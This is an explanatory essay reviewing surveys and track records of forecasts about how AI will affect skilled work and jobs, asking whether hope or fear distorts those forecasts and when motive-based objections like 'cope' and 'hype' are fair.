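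Even the smaller difference is hard to interpret, as Grace and colleagues point out. Thinking about a subject should improve people's forecasts, but people who were already worried may have chosen to think about it more. This selection effect would make careful thought appear to cause pessimism.

Many of the researchers had mixed expectations. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. More than half of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. The survey also asked how much concern different scenarios deserved, but Grace and colleagues could not tell whether people were concerned about a scenario because they thought it likely or because they thought it would be disastrous.

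### How soon will AI be capable?

No study seems to have measured how fearful or hopeful people were about AI and then compared when they expected it to do skilled work, though a few come close.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about catastrophic risk ("P(doom)" is slang for its probability). The survey asked for a preference rather than a forecast: when *should* people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists? Experts who wanted AGI sooner were more likely to see AI as a tool that people can control. Those who wanted it soon rated their agreement with "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it. Some of the experts who wanted AGI soon may have been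 thinking wishfully, but others may have wanted it because they had concluded that it would be safe.

Two of Field's other statements are closer to forecasts. The table shows average agreement, from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
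| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The people most worried about catastrophe were also the most confident that present methods would lead to AGI. This is weak evidence that fear makes people expect AGI sooner. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks it dangerous has a good reason to become a safety researcher, so the forecast may have come before the job. People could also reject the statement about AGI being too far away either because they think AGI is near or because they think a distant danger still deserves attention.

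The likelihood ratings that Brauner and colleagues collected roughly measure how soon people expect AI developments, because they cover the next ten years. Experts who rated the developments more positively also thought them more likely (a correlation of 0.39). This could be desirability bias, or people who expect AI to do a lot of good may be more likely to go into AI research. Among the public, the correlation was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

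This result shows that people who approve of AI do not expect more change from it overall than people who disapprove. It doesn't rule out wishful thinking in the public's forecasts, because each person's average covers both welcome and unwelcome scenarios. A hopeful person might overrate the welcome ones and a fearful person the unwelcome ones, and their averages could still come out the same.

In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 adults from a random sample of the Swedish population between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether they thought AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. About 41 per cent expected a very large increase in unemployment, and 28 per cent of all respondents expected it within ten years. Only 13 per cent expected that within ten years AI would do every kind of job as well as people.

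The researchers then sorted people into three groups by their answers to five of the questions, with the same statistical method that Borwein and colleagues used for Americans and Canadians. The table covers four of the developments and gives the percentage of each group expecting each one.

| Development | Optimists (47%) | Ambivalents (42%) | Sceptics (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 96 | 81 | 33 |
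| Major improvement in living standards | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Very large increase in unemployment | 21 | 70 | 8 |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 14 | 69 | 28 |

Fors Connolly and colleagues called people optimists partly because they had said that AI would not cause mass unemployment, so it would be circular to conclude that optimists forecast fewer job losses. The researchers did not ask people how they felt or publish the expected dates for each group.

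The wording of a question also changes forecast dates a lot, which would make any effect of mood harder to detect. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Half of the researchers gave a year for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each year. The first method put the task milestone 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

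Feelings and forecasts can also change together because of the same events. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Americans' concern about AI also jumped between those years, after the release of ChatGPT, but neither change necessarily caused the other.

### Does the strength of feeling matter more than its direction?

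The Swedish ambivalents and sceptics both doubted that AI would improve living standards, but they differed in how much they expected AI to do. This suggests that people with strong hopes or fears might expect AI to advance sooner than people who feel little about it.

Nobody has tested this directly, but the correlations that Brauner and colleagues published allow a rough check. Let L be a person's average rating for likelihood, R for risk and B for benefit, each measured in standard deviations. B − R then measures how favourably the person sees AI, and B + R measures how much he or she thinks is at stake, for good or ill. The correlation of each with L follows from the correlations between the three ratings:

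r(L, B − R) = (r(L,B) − r(L,R)) ÷ √(2 − 2r(R,B))

r(L, B + R) = (r(L,B) + r(L,R)) ÷ √(2 + 2r(R,B))

For the public, r(L,B) is 0.143, r(L,R) is 0.212 and r(R,B) is −0.639. The second formula therefore gives 0.355 ÷ 0.850, or 0.42. The full results are:

| Correlation with expected likelihood | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| How favourably people see AI (B − R) | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| How much they think is at stake (B + R) | 0.42 | 0.46 |

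In both groups, how much people thought was at stake predicted their expectations better than how favourably they saw AI, and among the public, favourability predicted almost nothing.

The calculation has several weaknesses. The ratings measure how large people think the risks and benefits are, not how strongly they feel about them. Someone who is sure that something will never happen may rate its risk as low for that reason, so the risk and likelihood ratings overlap. Some people may also tend to choose the high end of any scale, which would make all three ratings rise together.

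The Swedish dates show a similar pattern. In the most striking pair, people who expected mass unemployment early also tended to expect better living standards early, with a correlation of 0.59, the same as between mass unemployment and harm to democracy. On average, the dates correlated at 0.56 when both developments were good or both were bad, and at 0.45 when one was good and the other bad. Whether a person expects good or bad developments thus seems to make some difference, but a general sense that AI is moving fast or slowly seems to make more. Each correlation includes only people who expected both developments, probably fewer than 200 for unemployment and living standards, and some of them may simply have ticked the same box each time.

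AI researchers who gave earlier dates sometimes also gave higher chances to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did. Their median chance of an extremely good outcome was 15 per cent, against 10 per cent among North Americans, and their median chance of human extinction was 10 per cent, against 5 per cent. Researchers who had thought a lot about the issue also gave higher chances than others to both outcomes.

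The simplest explanation is that people's feelings come from their forecasts. Someone who expects AI to transform her profession within five years has much more reason to feel strongly about it than someone who expects little change, and whether she feels hope or fear will depend on her savings, her age and what she wants from her work. If that is right, people with strong feelings would tend to expect change sooner even if feelings never distorted anyone's forecast. But feelings could also affect forecasts, since people who are excited or frightened read more about AI, and much of what they read is about how fast it is moving.

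### How many jobs will go?

Many people who are not especially fearful of AI also expect it to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's June 2026 survey, the share of Americans who expected fewer jobs was 19 points larger than the share who were more concerned than excited about AI. Even if everyone in the concerned group expected fewer jobs, about two in five of the other respondents must have too.

Comparisons of experts with the public give conflicting answers. In two Pew surveys from 2024, the more hopeful group also made the more hopeful forecast about jobs. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47 per cent of American AI experts but only 11 per cent of the public were more excited than concerned about AI. Thirty-nine per cent of the experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared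 with 64 per cent of the public.

In Germany, experts were more hopeful about AI than the public but thought it more likely to destroy many jobs. Brauner and colleagues converted both groups' ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, where 0 is the midpoint. The experts gave "AI destroys many jobs" an average likelihood of 57, compared with 46 from the public. When asked whether this would be good or bad, the experts averaged +3 and the public −34. The experts were also less inclined than the public to think that AI threatened their own professional future.

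The different wording probably explains some of the conflict. An expert who expects AI to destroy many jobs, but as many new ones to appear, could say yes to the German question and no to the American one. Experts also differ from the public in education, income and job security as well as in mood, and any of these could affect their forecasts.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (staff of AI companies and policy researchers), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each respondent estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including the work of every freelance programmer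 and paralegal.

Economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14.0 per cent, superforecasters 12.6 per cent and the public 18.1 per cent. These differences are much smaller than the disagreement within each group. The middle half of the public, for example, gave answers between 5 and 25 per cent.

People then forecast the share of American adults who would have a job or be looking for one, which is now about 62 per cent. The table gives the median forecasts for 2050.

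| Group | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Yearly economic growth, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 4.0% |
| General public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, the public expected the smallest fall in the labour force and the AI experts expected the largest. Americans in general are far more worried about AI than AI experts are, so if fear led people to forecast greater job losses, the public should have expected the largest fall. The AI experts also expected the fastest growth, yet they forecast higher unemployment than the economists did (8 against 6 per cent) and a lower income for the typical household. Like the AI researchers who gave more weight to both extremes, they expected both larger benefits and larger harms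 from AI.

The comparison is still indirect, because Karger and colleagues grouped people by profession, not by how they felt about AI. They also recruited the members of the public from a website for paid studies, and these participants may have been less wary of AI than other Americans.

The study also indicates that a person's stance would have more room to affect job forecasts through their view of what AI does to jobs than through their view of how fast AI will progress. Karger and colleagues found that most of the spread in economists' forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty. For the size of the labour force in 2050, 40 per cent of the spread came from disagreement between economists about what would happen to jobs at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.2 per cent from disagreement about how fast AI would progress. The economists' written reasons were mostly about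 how quickly firms adopt new technology, how the population is ageing and how governments would respond.

If hope or fear affects economists' forecasts about jobs, it probably does so more through assumptions like these than through predictions of when AI will gain particular abilities. The figures may exaggerate the contrast, since two economists who both chose "rapid" could have imagined quite different machines. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because people's written reasons suggested they understood the scenarios in similar ways.

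What people want the government to do about AI is a poor guide to what they expect AI to do. The public and the economists differed only modestly in their forecasts for growth and the labour force, but 57 per cent of the public wanted the government to guarantee a job to everyone who wants one, compared with 14 per cent of economists.

### Does a forecast change how people feel?

If forecasts produce feelings, giving people an alarming forecast should make them more worried. Menon and Zhang tested this in a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults. One group received no forecast. The other three read that experts predicted AI could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how worried they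 were about losing work.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that the three groups given different timelines were, taken together, more concerned about job losses than the group that read nothing, but that earlier dates did not generally cause more concern than later ones. A UC Merced press page states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest people may have found 2060 more believable. With roughly 600 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed small differences between the dates.

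A larger problem is that the forecasts hardly changed people's expectations of when job losses would happen. The experiment can't show how people's feelings would change if they came to believe that AI would replace them by 2030, because most of them didn't believe it. Lergetporer and colleagues had a little more success when they showed German workers the official figure for their own occupation, which may have been more convincing than a general forecast about "transformative AI".

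There is even less evidence on whether feelings change forecasts. Field randomly gave experts one of four texts, including a vivid account of the near future, chosen for its emotional force, and an ordinary magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance and were similar whichever text people had read. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 per text. Thousands of people read the pessimistic political speech in Battiston and colleagues' study, but it did not make them rate the risk to their own jobs any higher. Neither study checked whether readers had become more frightened, so it is unclear whether the texts failed to change feelings or the feelings failed to change forecasts.

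No published experiment seems to have made people more fearful or more hopeful about AI and then asked how they expected it to affect skilled work. Researchers could easily ask translators or programmers to write for a few minutes about what frightens, angers or excites them about AI, while a comparison group wrote about something else. Everyone would then estimate probabilities by a set date, such as the chance that employment in their profession will fall by a tenth by 2030. If fear distorts forecasts, the frightened group should give higher probabilities than the comparison group. If Lerner and Keltner's results carry over to AI, the angry group should give lower ones.

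Such an experiment would need a better measure of feeling than a single scale from fear to hope, which cannot distinguish a person who feels both strongly from one who feels neither. In 2019, Kelley, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 10,005 people in eight countries to describe their feelings about AI in their own words. They sorted the answers into the four categories named in the title of their paper, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), and one answer could fall into several.

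An experiment of this kind would still capture only a mood that lasts a few minutes. To learn whether years of worry shape what people expect, researchers would have to ask the same workers about their feelings and forecasts repeatedly and see which changed first. Menon and Zhang could not do this because they surveyed each person only once. The year 2026 would have been a good time to try, since AI improved so quickly that many people must have revised their forecasts.

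## Whose forecasts have come closest so far?

Another way to find out whether fear or hope distorts forecasts is to wait and see which ones come true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this with political experts. In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going, and wondered what made them experts (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He later collected thousands of predictions as probabilities and scored them.

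### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If *p* is the probability a forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Suppose that at the start of 2026 two economists forecast whether American unemployment would reach 6 per cent by November. One put the probability at 70 per cent and the other at 30 per cent. Unemployment stayed below 6 per cent, so the first scores 0.7² = 0.49 and the second 0.3² = 0.09. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

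A single event proves little about a forecaster's accuracy, because things with a 30 per cent chance often happen. Scorers therefore average over many questions, and they need everyone to answer the same ones because some are much easier than others.

The Brier score also penalises exaggeration. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 30 per cent but says 70 to make people take notice, her expected score, by her own estimate, is 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.37. Saying 30 would give her a better expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A forecaster always gets her best expected score by stating her real belief, so exaggerating to alarm people or to sell them something makes it worse.

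To be scored, a forecast must specify what will happen, by when and with what probability. Andreessen's predicted jobs boom doesn't meet that standard, and neither does Amodei's 2025 warning, since saying that AI "could" destroy jobs is compatible with almost any outcome.

Even forecasts with dates can be too vague to grade conclusively. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks that forecast as missed. But Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted that AI systems would "function more like employees" that year, and in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) they judged their own prediction fairly accurate. Both verdicts are defensible because neither forecast defined what an agent had to do to count as an employee.

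### What AI can do

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The public and superforecasters underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Several of the forecasts come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an ongoing survey that Todd joined in August 2025.

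| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, bolder than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the average of every group: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
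| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving an open mathematics problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

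Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so his finding that sceptics were wrong supports his own position. But he also reports his misses. He gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86.

He gives two reasons for his low forecasts. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed that progress would fall partway back to the older, slower trend. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A score that doubles at regular intervals goes from 10 to 20 per cent as quickly as it went from 2 to 4, but he expected it to rise from 10 to only about 12 in that time.

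The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives a clearer comparison of superforecasters with experts. It covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 people took part, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent from experts in the field. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. The Brier scores for those two forecasts are about 0.95 and 0.84, so experts were less wrong but still badly wrong.

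Across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group did no better than a forecast that nothing would change. Superforecasters tended to expect little change, which probably helped them on most subjects but hurt them on AI. Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture by 2024 than actually occurred.

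A distant deadline can make a forecast look better than it is. In 2025 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. This happened the following year, giving the forecast a fairly good Brier score of 0.16. Todd's 7 per cent forecast scores far worse, but he was answering a harder question about the next two years.

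The company leaders' record depends on how strictly one grades it. By September 2026 AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed. These were one by Altman, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code that year, and Hinton's about radiologists. Todd grades the leaders less strictly because he asks how late the predicted event was. He suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18. Amodei's forecast roughly fits this rule if he meant Anthropic's own code, since Claude was writing over 90 per cent of it by September 2026, but not if he meant all the world's code.

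The leaders have also made larger forecasts that have not yet come due. In 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes this to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, and virtually all the remote scientific work in most companies. If such AI does not arrive in the next few months, "slightly too optimistic" will seem too mild a description of the leaders' forecasts.

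### The 47 per cent

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of computerisation, which is the most famous number in the debate about jobs. With help from machine-learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations 1 if the group thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of their tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. A statistical model learned how these labels related to nine traits, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and estimated the probability of computerisation for each of 702 occupations. The 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations with a probability of 0.7 or more.

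The 47 per cent figure depends on where Frey and Osborne drew the line. All roofers' helpers, at 0.72, counted towards it, while no maids or housekeeping cleaners, at 0.69, did. The figure measures exposure, and does not mean that 47 per cent of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to forecast how occupations would change, and in *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018) they insisted that the study "wasn't even a prediction".

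Frey and Osborne did not forecast that half of jobs would disappear, but their 2013 paper gave readers some reason to think they had. It suggested a period of "perhaps a decade or two" and stated that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Critics have therefore treated the 47 percent figure as a failed forecast. ITIF, an American technology policy institute, does so in the title of *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), and it is right that nothing like half of jobs disappeared.

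A fairer test is whether the occupations rated riskier lost more jobs than those rated safer. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, checked this against American employment from 2013 to 2018. Once they accounted for whether an occupation's work was routine, which economists already used to predict the effects of computers, the 2013 scores explained nothing more. They also questioned the workshop's original labels, which marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable even though the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting accounts.

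A later check, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), matched 70 occupations with the scores, followed them from 2019 to 2024 and found a modest pattern in the expected direction. Employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in high-risk occupations and 6 per cent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 per cent in low-risk ones. These averages give small occupations as much weight as large ones. The high-risk group would also show a fall of about 6 per cent without fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131 per cent. The pandemic also disrupted many of these jobs.

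Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores have held up worst for skilled work. They put the probability of automation at 0.038 for writers, 0.047 for mathematicians and 0.38 for translators, because Frey and Osborne thought that originality and social skill would hold computers back for a decade or two. AI now proves famous theorems and drafts contracts, so the scores were too low as estimates of what it would be able to do by now. They were less wrong about jobs, since employment of writers rose by 4 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while that of translators fell by 9 per cent.

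### The warnings of 2025 and the jobs figures

The warnings of 2025 were much more specific. Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent by 2030. Eighteen months later, in November 2026, American unemployment was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). About 6.9 million people were unemployed, and a rate of 10 per cent would mean about 17 million.

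Low unemployment can hide a weak job market. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. But if all of them had stayed and were looking for work, the rate would still be only about 4.6 per cent. Analysts disagreed about the cause of the weak hiring. One called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that employers had run out of people to hire.

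Direct counts of jobs lost to AI are also small, but they disagree. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that YouGov ran for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, which would be roughly five million people, or 24 times Goldman's count.

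Neither number is reliable. Companies may not mention AI when they cut staff, or may blame AI for cuts to impress investors. Workers often can't know why they lost a job, and 3 per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, so a few careless answers would noticeably change the figure. Dixon also surveyed only people who had jobs. If half of all unemployed people had lost their last job to AI, including them would raise the share to about 5 per cent, but that still leaves out people who had given up looking.

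More of Dixon's respondents reported gains. Six per cent had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. But the people who gained may not be the people who lost. Similarly, Goldman estimates that data centres have brought 319,000 more construction jobs than the earlier trend implied, but a laid-off copywriter is unlikely to get one of them.

Employment in call centres has declined more clearly. Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, reported in October 2026 that worldwide call-centre employment had fallen 5.3 per cent from its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The fall began in rich countries as chatbots spread. Call-centre jobs are not skilled in the sense used here, but they are among the most exposed to AI, so the size of the drop over almost three years indicates how slowly replacement can proceed.

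The best evidence on skilled work concerns beginners. Employment has fallen among young software developers, and Anthropic found tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers. These changes are in the direction Amodei warned of but far smaller, and Anthropic found no general rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI. Amodei also warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, but it would be hard to tell when that had happened because no official statistic counts such jobs.

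The most accurate job forecasts so far are those that expected little to happen yet. Todd, for example, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and most other forecasters agreed. Forecasts of a boom have been no more accurate than forecasts of a collapse.

Most of the important job forecasts are not yet due:

| Forecast | Due |
|---|---|
| Amodei: unemployment of 10 to 20%, and half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | May 2030 |
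| Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament: share of people in the labour force in rich countries | 2030 |
| 18% of American workers in Gallup's February 2026 survey: own job likely to go | February 2031 |
| Frey and Osborne's "decade or two", if one treats it as a forecast | 2033 at the latest |
| 71% of Americans in Pew's June 2026 survey: fewer jobs | 2046 |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues: 58.3% of adults in the labour force | 2050 |

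Of the forecasts that give a specific number, Amodei's has the nearest deadline. The calm job market in late 2026 is some evidence against his forecast, because a gradual change should have begun to show. But unemployment can rise quickly, as it did in the United States between December 2007 and October 2009, when it went from 5 to 10 per cent.

### Did the fearful or the hopeful do better?

None of these reviews measured how forecasters felt about AI, so the only evidence on how feelings relate to accuracy comes from groups whose members tend to be either hopeful or worried. The American public is much more worried about AI than the experts are, yet it underestimated AI's progress by more, so fear did not make it expect too much. The public also knows less about AI, which is enough to explain its larger error.

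Some well-informed people are also very worried about AI, and they forecast well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the answers of 421 people, most of whom had some experience working in or studying AI. Three quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do every task better than people would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. Most of the panel that Todd joined the following August expected a lower score than that even by the end of 2026.

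The worried group was not always so accurate. It expected too much progress on the programming test SWE-bench Verified (88 per cent against an actual 81) and too little on a test of hacking skill (62 against 82). It underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Its worst overestimate was of how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, which it put at 2 per cent when the actual figure was about 0.6. Some respondents had thought that job losses would attract public attention.

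Lifland and Kokotajlo, who are also alarmed about AI, overestimated its progress. Their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI reaching superhuman ability within about two years. In February 2026 they calculated that real progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. One would expect frightened people to overestimate progress, though company leaders, who have every reason to sound hopeful, did so too.

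The forecasters who did well, whether alarmed or enthusiastic, follow AI closely and expected it to keep improving rapidly. That expectation probably explains their success better than their hopes or fears do. Being an AI expert is also a poor guide to whether someone is hopeful or fearful. Fewer than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed were more excited than concerned, so calling experts "the hopeful group" misdescribes most of them. Amodei is both hopeful and fearful.

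Comparisons between people within a group avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between respondents who expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030 and those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how large a risk they saw from AI or other threats by 2100. But people can see a large risk without being afraid, and few of the 38 settled questions were about AI. In 2030, the tournament's forecasts of labour-force participation can be checked to see whether the people who saw the most danger in AI were better or worse at forecasting its effect on work.

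## When is it fair to discount an argument because the speaker is afraid or stands to gain?

People who disagree about AI and skilled work often answer a claim by explaining why the speaker would want to believe it. Some accuse sceptics of "cope", internet slang for a comforting belief that helps someone avoid an unpleasant truth, and assume they deny what AI can do because they fear for their jobs. Others accuse enthusiasts of "hype", meaning that people who sell AI or invest in it exaggerate what it can do.

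In an interview for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner who has since joined OpenAI, described "a lot of 'cope' going on among mathematicians". He said they noticed that AI was not yet as good as they were and concluded that it never would be (quoted in O'Toole, 2026, *Candidate for melancholy quotation of the year*). The computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, advised people not to listen to the chief executives of AI companies, who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Axios, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*). LeCun is himself executive chairman of an AI company, AMI Labs.

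### Arguments and testimony

An argument gives reasons that a listener can check, while testimony relies on trust in the speaker. Suppose Marta, the hypothetical translator, argues that courts accept only translations that a named person has certified, that software cannot certify anything, and that courts will therefore keep paying people like her. Her mortgage gives her a motive for believing this, but it has no bearing on whether she is right. Anyone can look up the courts' rules. Anyone can also question the weak point of her argument, which is that one translator might certify ten times as many machine drafts. If she says instead that after thirty years of translating she just knows AI will never manage a Polish court judgment, she is giving testimony, and a listener may reasonably ask whether she would say so even if it were false.

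C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the mistake of attacking the speaker instead of examining the argument. He named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis considers someone who has done his accounts and thinks he has plenty of money in the bank. Speculating about wishful thinking will not settle whether he is right, and the only way to find out is "to sit down and work through the sum yourself". If the sum is wrong, one can then ask why he got it wrong.

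Accusations of cope can be Bulverism even when the accuser has a good argument available. Louis Rosenberg, the chief executive of an AI company, writes in VentureBeat that the public has fallen into "a collective state of AI denial", and that denial is the first stage of grief. He also points to AI's rapid progress, which is a reason to think the doubters wrong. He could have diagnosed them with grief even if they were right, so the diagnosis adds nothing to that reason. The linguist Emily Bender replies in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, that people who oppose AI are fighting it and have not accepted his premise. She fairly objects that he argues with unnamed "pundits" and "voices", since readers cannot check what those people claimed. She also mentions his job, which is no more a reason to reject his argument than grief would be to reject hers.

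Borretti's *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* uses the word "cope" freely, but it also lists reassuring claims about AI and mathematics, such as that people will still direct the AIs, and answers them one at a time. Readers can judge the answers without deciding whether the people who make those claims are only comforting themselves.

Philosophers call an attack on the speaker an *ad hominem* argument. Hitchcock notes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that textbooks usually treat it as a fallacy, including a "circumstantial" type that blames someone's position on self-interest or bias. Calling an argument "cope" or "hype" fits that definition. But Douglas Walton argues in *Personal attack in argumentation* (2012) that such attacks are not always fallacious, because a person's motives are sometimes relevant. His *Case Study of the Use of a Circumstantial Ad Hominem* (2000)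 distinguishes a weak argument from a fallacious one, which obstructs the purpose of the conversation. "You would say that, you're a translator" is a weak argument if it is only a call for caution, but a fallacy if it stops listeners from looking up the courts' rules.

Many arguments contain a premise that listeners have to take on trust. A software company might argue that its program makes one serious error in a thousand contracts, that human translators make five, and that clients who care about accuracy should therefore switch. The reasoning is sound, but both figures come from the company. Because the company stands to gain, clients have good reason to ask for the contracts and count the errors, but not to doubt the rest of the argument.

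### How much is interested testimony worth?

The novelist Upton Sinclair, who ran for governor of California in 1934, used to tell audiences that it is "difficult to get a man to understand something, when his salary depends" on not understanding it. The quotations website WIST (2020) traces the wording to his 1935 book about the campaign. The remark applies equally to a lawyer who doubts AI and a salesman who praises it. It also covers honest people, since someone who fails to understand something is not lying about it. But Sinclair said only that understanding is difficult for such people, so their arguments may still have some value.

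Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much:

odds after = odds before × (chance of hearing the statement if it is true ÷ chance of hearing it if it is false)

A listener has no idea whether AI can do a professional's job, so she starts from even odds. The professional tells her, "AI cannot do my job." Suppose he would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, perhaps because he was frightened or had never tried the software. The odds that he is right are then 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60 per cent.

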